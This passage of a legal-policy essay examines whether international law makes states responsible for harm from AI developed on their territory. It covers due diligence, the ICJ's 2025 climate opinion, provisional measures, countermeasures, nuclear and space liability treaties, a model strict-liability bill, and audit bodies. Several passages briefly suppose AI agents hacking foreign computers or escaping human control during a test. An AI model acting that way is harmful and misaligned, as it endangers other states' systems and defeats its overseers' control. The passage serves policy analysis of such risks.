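Lawyers have debated this question most directly over solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has deployed it, but it could disrupt monsoons, and stopping it suddenly could cause rapid warming. As with advanced AI, governments have to decide what the duty of prevention requires before any damage occurs.

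Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, describes three ways to read the duty. The strictest bars states from deploying a technology until they can rule out significant cross-border harm. A moderate reading lets them deploy it if they meet safeguards such as assessment and openness. The weakest lets them deploy it if they try to reduce the side effects and deal with any harm. She finds support for the strict reading in the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, and for the moderate one in the Council of Europe's AI convention.

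Sulyok rejects the weakest reading because both the ILC and the ICJ apply the duty to the risk of harm as well as to harm itself. But she acknowledges that no judgment has found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty without material harm. That is true only if the duty to assess is separate from the duty to prevent, because Costa Rica was found to have breached the duty to assess without proof of significant harm. Judges can easily tell whether a government carried out an assessment, but find it much harder to decide whether its rules were strict enough when those rules have not yet failed.

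The decided cases fit the moderate reading best. The ICJ faulted Uruguay and Costa Rica for skipping steps, but it did not order Uruguay to dismantle the mill or Costa Rica to remove the road. The strict reading also suits solar geoengineering better than AI. Particles in the upper atmosphere would affect other countries even if everything went to plan, whereas an AI system might never harm anyone abroad.

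Sulyok also argues that a few states could not escape the duty by making a treaty among themselves, because a treaty cannot impose burdens on states that have not agreed to it. By the same reasoning, a deal between the United States and China on acceptable AI risks would not settle what either owes other states.

### The climate opinion

On 23 July 2025, two months after Sulyok's article appeared, the ICJ answered some of these questions in an advisory opinion on climate change (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion in March 2023. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the Assembly and certain other bodies can request them without any state's consent.

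The court held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate as well as pollution that crosses a particular border. The duty applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has occurred, and it requires more care as the harm becomes more likely or more serious. For the climate, the court called the standard of due diligence "stringent" because the scientific evidence for the risk is indisputable.

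A diligent state needs laws, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them. It must seek out the scientific information it needs to judge the danger, and use readily available technology to reduce it. The court also expects it to take account of international standards, including some non-binding ones, to assess major projects, and to notify and consult other states where necessary. A state with limited means is held to a lower standard but is not excused altogether.

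Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for emissions by private companies. The court answered that the companies' conduct need not be attributed to the state, because the breach is the state's own failure to regulate them. B's claim about A's AI companies would in principle be the same.

The court also held that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not". The state must stop a continuing breach, and may have to promise not to repeat it, even if nobody has suffered damage. Stopping could mean revoking the laws or other measures that caused the breach. A claimant needs to prove damage and a causal link to the breach only if it wants reparation.

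This is the clearest support for responsibility before harm, but the court did not have to apply the principle to harm that had not yet happened, because it found that emissions were already causing significant harm. In another passage it described the wrongful conduct as acts or omissions "causing significant harm to the climate system". A government with weak AI rules could cite that passage to argue that responsibility still requires harm, although the court's general statement goes against that argument.

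The court kept the flexible causation test from Congo's case against Uganda. It rejected some states' argument that nobody could trace climate damage to a particular government, and it also rejected other states' request that it presume the link. Scientists can often show whether climate change contributed to a flood or a drought. The claimant must then show how much of its loss comes from a particular state's breach. Several states can be responsible for the same damage, and a claimant may pursue one without the others.

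The court held that states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole (an obligation *erga omnes*). Even an uninjured state may therefore demand that a breach stop, ask for guarantees against repetition, and seek reparation for the injured states, though not for itself. It still cannot bring a case unless the defendant has consented to a court's jurisdiction.

The judges did not name any state in breach or calculate what anyone owed, and they described international law's role in solving the problem as "important but ultimately limited". But the customary duties they identified bind states independently of any treaty. Foster points out in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that these duties apply to the United States even after it leaves the Paris Agreement.

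An opinion can also change the politics of a dispute. Britain dismissed the ICJ's 2019 opinion that it should give up the Chagos Islands, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty over them to Mauritius. Britain also wanted to secure the military base on the islands, so the opinion was only part of the reason.

### Would the same reasoning apply to AI?

Several parts of the opinion are not specific to climate change. The court took its account of reasonable effort from *Bosnian Genocide*, and the rule that responsibility does not require damage is part of the general law of state responsibility. The court also agreed with an earlier ruling that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". After AI agents broke into government websites in 2026, any government that hosts their developers would struggle to claim that it had seen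 no such signs. Regulating a few AI companies would also be simpler than regulating millions of sources of greenhouse gases.

However, the underlying duty in the opinion concerns the environment. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) concludes that the court treated due diligence only as a standard for judging whether states meet other obligations, so B still needs a rule that protects its port's computers.

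Scientists also agree much less about the risks of AI than about climate change. The court could call for stringent care because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had assessed the evidence over decades and governments had accepted its reports. Researchers disagree widely about whether AI could cause human extinction. They have far less reason to disagree about whether AI agents can break into computers, because agents have already done it. The opinion would therefore help more with a claim about weak controls on hacking than with one about extinction, where early action matters most.

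Climate treaties also gave the court a benchmark. It suggested that a state that fully complies with them probably meets most of its customary duties, and that a state that neither joins them nor cooperates in an equivalent way must show that its policies are adequate. Foster wonders whether this reverses the usual burden of proof. No AI treaty sets a comparable goal. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets each government decide much of how to implement it, so a court would have to rely on national laws, technical standards and companies' own safety tests.

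It is also uncertain whether states owe any duty about AI to the international community as a whole. The court found that states owe their climate duties to that community because they share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere. Every state has at least as strong an interest in preventing human extinction, but the court would have to extend its reasoning from shared commons to a technology that private companies own.

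The General Assembly, where neither the United States nor China has a veto, could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on AI. When the Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the court replied in 1996 that their use would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them when its own survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. With little agreed science or treaty law to guide them, judges could be just as inconclusive about AI.

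### Do states already have to regulate extinction risk?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to act against the risk of extinction from AI, without waiting for a new treaty. They start from the claim that this risk is above zero, although nobody knows its exact probability. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They then rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. They consider it a general principle of international law and argue that, combined with the right to life, it obliges governments to regulate AI before anyone can prove how dangerous it is.

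The precautionary principle cannot support that conclusion alone. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its legal scope is still debated, and in the climate opinion the ICJ treated it as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules. It can make a duty stricter, but only if that duty already exists. The best-known version of the principle, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, refers to "cost-effective measures". That wording supports safety tests and inspections more clearly than a ban on advanced AI.

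The right to life could supply the missing duty. The main treaty on this right is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Human Rights Committee monitors. The Committee says that states must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private actors, and that a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. The Committee's views are not binding, but they fit this argument closely.

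Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction, which would be a serious obstacle to a claim about hospitals abroad. This limit matters less for extinction, because residents of the developer's host state would die too, and that state would owe them protection even if it owed nothing to foreigners.

The best test so far of whether inadequate regulation violates human rights law is an April 2024 ruling against Switzerland. The European Court of Human Rights held that the country had violated the right to private and family life because its climate rules had serious gaps, including the lack of a carbon budget. The association of older women that sued did not have to prove that better rules would have prevented a particular death. But the court did not decide the case under the right to life, and it relied on strong scientific evidence, which Druzin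 and colleagues concede is missing for extinction caused by AI.

A claim against the leading AI states would also be hard to enforce. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it. The United States is a party and has accepted a procedure that lets other states complain to the Committee, but that procedure leads to conciliation and no state has ever used it.

The argument therefore plausibly supports a modest duty. A government that knows serious researchers fear a catastrophe probably cannot ignore the danger and still claim to protect life. It is much less clear that the law specifies how strict that government's rules must be, and a state with a small testing institute could say that it had already acted.

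### Asking a court to act before the damage

A claimant that fears harm while its case is pending can ask the ICJ for provisional measures, which are binding orders that protect its rights until judgment. It must show that the court has jurisdiction *prima facie*, meaning that a treaty or declaration appears to cover the dispute, and that the rights it claims are at least plausible. The measures must be linked to those rights, and there must be a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the court decides the case.

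Irreversibility makes compensation less useful, but it helps an applicant who asks a court to act before the harm happens. A judgment years later could not restore lives or retrieve a model's weights once thousands of people had copied them. But the applicant would also have to show that the danger was imminent, and cases about dangerous industrial plants suggest that this is difficult.

In July 2006 the ICJ voted 14 to 1 to refuse Argentina's request to halt construction of the pulp mills, because building them posed no imminent threat of irreparable damage to the river. It warned Uruguay that any construction was at Uruguay's own risk. By the same logic, a court might refuse to stop a company from training a model on the ground that the danger would begin only when the model started operating. A court that waited until then could be too late to stop an agent that escapes during an internal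 test.

Courts may be more willing to order governments to share information than to stop a project. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from starting up a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. The tribunal did not find the situation urgent enough to do so, but it ordered the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks and consult on preventing pollution. Under a similar order about an AI project, the claimant would get the inspectors' findings while there was still time to act.

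The ICJ can move very quickly when the date of the threatened harm is fixed. In 1999 Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen convicted of murder, and had already executed his brother Karl. Officials had not told either brother of his right to help from a German consulate. Germany sued the United States on the evening of 2 March. About 24 hours later, without a hearing, the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to stop the execution until the court decided the case.

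The US government passed the order to Arizona's governor without urging her to comply, and told the Supreme Court the order was not binding. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. In 2001 the ICJ held that its provisional orders are binding and that the United States had broken this one. Germany could sue only because of the protocol on consular disputes that the United States later left.

Since that judgment, states have complied with the substance of these orders in only about half of cases, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, in the Columbia Journal of Transnational Law, gives a similar figure and says the rate is declining. States comply with final judgments much more often, though many of these orders concerned wars and other violent disputes in which governments had strong reasons to resist. Nicaragua was one of the states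 that disobeyed, as the ICJ found in its 2015 judgment about the road.

A state can also defy an order to prevent harm. In June 1973 the ICJ ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France tested again the next month, and in January 1974 it ended its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

By contrast, Völkerrechtsblog reports that states have always obeyed orders to send the court a report on what they have done. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) explains that new rules have made such reports public since 2 February 2026. A state worried about a foreign AI project might therefore gain more from an order to report on safety inspections than from an order to stop the project. Reports could mislead, but they would commit the reporting government to a version of events that other states could check.

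A court can also issue an early order and later find that it has no jurisdiction over the claims behind it. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ignored the order. *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads* notes that the court later found it had no jurisdiction over two of Ukraine's core claims. A company that had suspended an expensive training run for two years under such an order would have lost its lead because of claims the court could not decide.

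### Why a state cannot retaliate against a danger alone

If no court is available, state B may consider countermeasures. These are normally unlawful steps, such as suspending a trade treaty, that an injured state takes to make another state comply with the law. They are excused only if the other state has already breached an obligation. Without that requirement, any government could abandon its own obligations by predicting that another would breach theirs.

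The ILC's articles on state responsibility also limit B's response. B must normally ask A to comply and offer to negotiate before it responds, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end once A complies. If B is mistaken about A's breach, B's response is itself wrongful.

Suppose state B believes that a company in state A is about to train a model that could escape human control. B can justify sabotaging the company's servers as a countermeasure only if A has breached an obligation; the danger of the project is not enough. Whether inadequate regulation counts as a breach therefore matters even if B never goes to court. If A has assessed the project and inspects it properly, B has no breach to rely on, however sincere its fear. B has a better argument if A has ignored the danger entirely, but it must still identify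 a binding duty that A owes it.

B can take unfriendly but lawful steps even if A has not breached any obligation. If no treaty forbids it, B could stop buying A's AI products or refuse to let the company build data centres on its territory. These steps are slower than sabotage, but they carry less risk of escalation if B has misjudged the project.

A state may also plead necessity, which does not depend on anyone else's breach. It may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed that obligation. It cannot plead necessity to justify an armed attack.

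Hungary argued that necessity excused it for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube in 1989, citing dangers to the environment and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the ICJ accepted that these were essential interests, but found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways. It added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to occur. A state that sabotaged a foreign AI project to prevent extinction would be protecting an essential interest, but it would have to prove a danger whose probability experts still dispute. Scientific uncertainty would weaken that state's case for breaking the law, though it does not excuse the host government for doing nothing.

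## What could deter where interstate claims do not?

An interstate claim over AI harm can fail for lack of consent or proof, take years, or end in an unpaid judgment. For other dangerous activities, governments have removed some of these barriers by requiring compensation without proof of fault or by having outsiders check on states before anyone is hurt.

### States that pay without being at fault

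Under the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. These include anything launched from its territory. If a private American rocket fell on a Mexican village, the United States would owe compensation even if its officials had supervised the launch carefully.

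Mexico would not have to sue in American courts first. If a year of negotiation failed, either government could demand a three-member claims commission. If one of them appointed nobody, the chairman would decide alone, so the launching state could not block a ruling. Mexico could have a decision about two and a half years after submitting its documents, much sooner than in the ICJ cases described earlier. But the decision is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. Otherwise it is a recommendation, and the launching state can refuse to pay.

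The convention covers death, injury and damage to property. It does not cover purely economic loss, according to Perry's *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (2026). An AI treaty with the same wording might therefore not cover the port's lost trade.

Canada's claim over Cosmos 954, which ended in a settlement, is the only time in more than fifty years that a state has invoked the convention. Perry argues that the convention loses its deterrent effect because it makes states liable rather than the private operators who create the risk. However, governments can pass the cost on to operators. Dempsey (2016), in *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities*, lists protecting the treasury from liability among the reasons a growing number of states have adopted space laws. The United States requires companies to insure against the maximum probable loss before a launch, and Britain's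 Outer Space Act of 1986 made operators reimburse the government for claims.

A treaty that states have almost never used may therefore have changed how they supervise companies. It would be only one reason for the change, though. Dempsey also mentions public safety and the wish to attract investment, and a separate 1967 treaty already required states to authorise and supervise private space activities.

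Strict liability also requires the victim to prove where the harm came from. That was easy for Canada, but it is much harder in orbit, where the convention also requires proof of fault. Akilimali (2026), on Völkerrechtsblog, reports that more than 1.1 million pieces of debris at least a centimetre across circle the Earth, while surveillance networks track fewer than 37,000 objects. Copies of an AI model could be as hard to trace, so an AI version of the convention would need a register of powerful models or some other way to identify them.

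### Operators that pay up to a limit

The nuclear liability conventions make the operator of a reactor liable instead of the state. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator pays regardless of fault and must carry insurance or other financial security. Victims can claim only from the operator (known as channelling), and normally only in the courts of the country where the accident happened. A foreign victim therefore knows whom to sue and where, and does not need a government to bring the claim. In return, the conventions allow a cap on the operator's liability and set deadlines for claims.

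Public money can cover some of the loss that exceeds private insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes three layers of compensation for nuclear accidents under the Paris system: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a newer convention creates a further international fund and reserves half of it for victims outside the country where the accident happened.

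These public funds compensate victims but do little to deter operators, who lose nothing when the public pays. A cap on liability weakens deterrence further, because an operator could ignore most of the loss from a major accident. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed 10 trillion yen, many times the €1.5 billion in the three Paris layers.

Insurers may provide some of the deterrence that interstate claims do not. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes limited, strict and exclusive liability for AI developers, with compulsory insurance, for events that cause or easily could have caused a catastrophe. Trout draws on the nuclear industry to predict that insurers would model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. The proposal is meant to supplement regulation, and it depends on insurers being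 willing to sell AI companies far more cover than they do now.

The conventions have hardly been tested. WNTI (2024), a nuclear transport industry body, notes that there has never been a nuclear incident in transport, although about 15 million packages of radioactive material travel each year. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and Japan belonged to no nuclear liability convention at the time of the Fukushima accident.

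Membership is still incomplete, and the rules apply only between countries that have joined (WNTI, 2026). The Vienna Convention had 48 parties in January 2026 (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026), and Tran notes that China is in neither system. The IAEA's *Fifth Meeting on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025) reports that more than 100 delegates were still working towards a global regime 65 years after the Paris Convention.

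### Strict liability for AI developers

A country can also make its own AI developers strictly liable without waiting for a treaty. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). Developers that have trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations would have to pay for any catastrophic harm their models caused, and could not argue in their defence that a model had acted autonomously.

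The bill counts harm as catastrophic if it involves at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) cites help with developing a bioweapon as one way such harm could arise.

Foreign victims could benefit because the bill covers harm anywhere if someone used the model from within the U.S. state that passed it, and it lets "any person" who suffers catastrophic harm sue. If a model run by staff in California killed 200 people in Norway, their families could have a claim without Norway making any claim against the United States. But the port in the earlier example would probably get nothing, because the bill borrows a federal definition of critical infrastructure that covers systems vital to the United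 States, and a week of lost trade is not property damage.

Causation would be somewhat less of an obstacle. All the frontier developers that contributed to a model's relevant capabilities or deployment would be jointly liable, so a victim could claim the full loss from one of them, which could then recover shares from the others. A company that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release. The victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes fuller safety documentation because secrecy about testing and safeguards makes liability hard to establish.

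This bill would put more pressure on developers than the treaties do, because the company that takes the risk would pay. However, it does not require insurance for losses larger than the company could pay. A proposal on Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, would make leading AI companies jointly cover catastrophic losses that one of them could not pay. Each company would then have a reason to care about its competitors' safety. American nuclear reactor operators already have a similar arrangement for losses above their individual insurance.

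### Funds that pay without a lawsuit

Tran also looks at schemes that compensate people across borders regardless of who was at fault. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international bodies including the World Health Organization set up such programmes for people harmed by vaccines. People in countries with weak courts, or even in war zones, could apply, and manufacturers could supply vaccines without the threat of lawsuits everywhere.

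That bargain made sense when governments wanted companies to move faster. Tran doubts it suits AI, where private companies keep the profits and public money would cover the losses. Such a fund could encourage carelessness unless developers paid into it according to their risk. Tran also thinks deciding who should pay would be difficult, because a small company in a poor country may run a system built on a large foreign developer's model. The paper proposes no specific institution, and says rivalry between the United States and China is likely to make one hard to negotiate.

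| Barrier | Space convention | Nuclear conventions | Model AI bill | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Joining allows a ruling, usually not a binding one | Victims sue the operator, if the states involved have joined | Developers cannot refuse to be sued | Victims apply directly |
| Proof of fault | Not needed for harm on the ground | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Causation | Still needed | Still needed | Still needed, but developers share liability | Still needed, usually with a simpler procedure |
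| Delay | About two and a half years | Depends on national courts | Depends on American courts | Short, if the fund has money |
| Inability to pay | The state can pay | Insurance and public funds, up to a limit | Not solved | Depends on the fund |
| Main effect | Compensates; may deter through licensing | Compensates; deters up to the cap | Deters up to the company's worth | Compensates |

All four arrangements wait for someone to be hurt.

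### Supervision that needs no victim

Aviation regulators check how well governments oversee airlines without waiting for a crash. Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited whether governments certify airlines properly and employ enough qualified inspectors. If it finds a serious failing that a government does not promptly fix, it publishes a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground an airline, but countries can bar foreign airlines from flying in. The United States runs its own assessments, and when a country's regulator fails one, that country's airlines cannot add new flights to American airports.

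Governments have responded to these measures. India lost its top American rating in January 2014, hired more inspectors and regained the rating in April 2015. After ICAO published a concern about Thailand in 2015, Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted the concern in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. Both countries strengthened their supervision of private companies, as a due diligence claim would demand, without anyone having to prove that either country was at fault for a crash.

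Nuclear safeguards, by contrast, are designed to detect deception by the state itself. IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with the material they find. Missing uranium, an undeclared site or a refusal of access can lead the agency's board to report the country to the UN Security Council, which decides on any penalty.

The results have been mixed. The board reported Iran in 2006, and years of sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 per cent and accept closer inspection, but it expanded its programme again after the United States left the deal in 2018. The board reported North Korea in 1993, but the country announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty also doesn't require its five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept full safeguards.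 An AI treaty with the same exemption would exclude most of the leading developers.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its experts review each country's laws and enforcement. Countries with serious weaknesses get a deadline to improve, and those that miss it can end up on a public list. Banks then check transactions with the listed country more closely. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

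Pakistan was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from 2018 to 2022. In 2020 a Pakistani court jailed Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism. India accuses him of planning the 2008 attacks on Mumbai and had pressed Pakistan for years to act against him. Pakistan had other reasons to want better relations with the West, but the political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were more likely than others to bring their laws against terrorist financing up to standard.

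But listing depends on economic power. In 2016 the FATF's reviewers criticised the United States for letting people hide who owned companies, but the group never listed it. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. A country at the centre of the financial system has less to fear from banks than Pakistan does, and the leading AI states are similarly central to the AI industry.

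### Should an international AI agency supervise states or companies?

No existing body audits governments or developers in this way for AI. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes AI agreements that are too narrow, have too few members or lack enforcement. The United Nations has a mandate for a scientific panel and a forum for governments, which can inform policy but are not meant to inspect anyone.

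An agency that supervised states would check whether each government had competent inspectors, whether it required developers to report incidents, and whether it read the reports. In the port example, its auditors might have found, months before the agent reached B, that state A's regulator was filing reports without reading them. The strongest argument for this design is that governments already accept similar audits in aviation. The agency would not need to see a company's most valuable secrets, and one audit could improve the supervision of every developer in a country.

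The agency's findings would need to have consequences even if B never brought a claim against A. If the agency could only publish a report, B would have better evidence for a claim but would face the same barriers as before. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards, and members could ban imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries or stop selling those countries specialised chips.

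Losing access to foreign markets would matter even to a developer whose dangerous model never left its laboratory, because the company would still want to sell its other products. But the threat has to be believable. The United States can turn away an Indian airline with little harm to itself, while a country that banned American AI might deprive its own hospitals and businesses of tools they use. A large group of importing countries acting together would have a better chance, especially if they started with limited penalties, such as barring uncertified suppliers from government contracts.

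An agency that supervised companies could address the danger directly. It might license the largest training runs, inspect test environments and suspend a trial after an escape. It would not have to wait for a state to be injured, and nobody would need to decide whether a government had been careless. This is the stronger design against irreversible harm, because inspectors could stop a project before the harm occurred.

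States have sometimes let international bodies inspect or regulate private companies, but only for narrow purposes. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit private chemical plants, including plants in the United States and China, to check that nobody is diverting chemicals to weapons, but they cannot shut a plant down. The International Seabed Authority has more power. Companies need a contract from it to explore for minerals in the international seabed, and it can fine them or end the contract. Under a similar arrangement for AI, developers would have to show inspectors their models and security systems, which both companies and defence ministries would resist.

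The seabed system also shows how a company might avoid international licensing. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, held exploration rights from the authority through subsidiaries sponsored by small Pacific states. In April 2025 it applied instead for a mining permit from the United States, which has never joined the system. An AI developer could try the same if even one country with enough chips and electricity stayed outside the agency. A licensing system doesn't need states to consent to each claim, but host states still have to join it and let inspectors in.

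### What due diligence would still add

The duty of due diligence would matter most for states that stayed outside the agency. The treaty would not bind them, but the ICJ's climate opinion suggests that a court could use the treaty's standards to judge whether they had taken reasonable care. If 60 countries required developers to report escaped agents within a day, a state with no reporting rule would have to explain why.

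The agency's member states would still have duties. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a country sponsoring a seabed mining company must use due diligence to make it follow the rules, even though the company has its own contract with the International Seabed Authority. An AI licence would work best with the same arrangement, because local police and regulators would have to enforce a suspension.

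Due diligence could also support pressure on outsiders. Members could usually refuse to buy an outsider's AI systems without showing that it had breached any duty. But to justify countermeasures, such as suspending a trade treaty, they would need to show that the outsider had breached a duty it owed them. The agency's reports could provide evidence of carelessness and help members explain their actions to other governments, but they could not settle whether the duty of due diligence covers attacks on computer networks.
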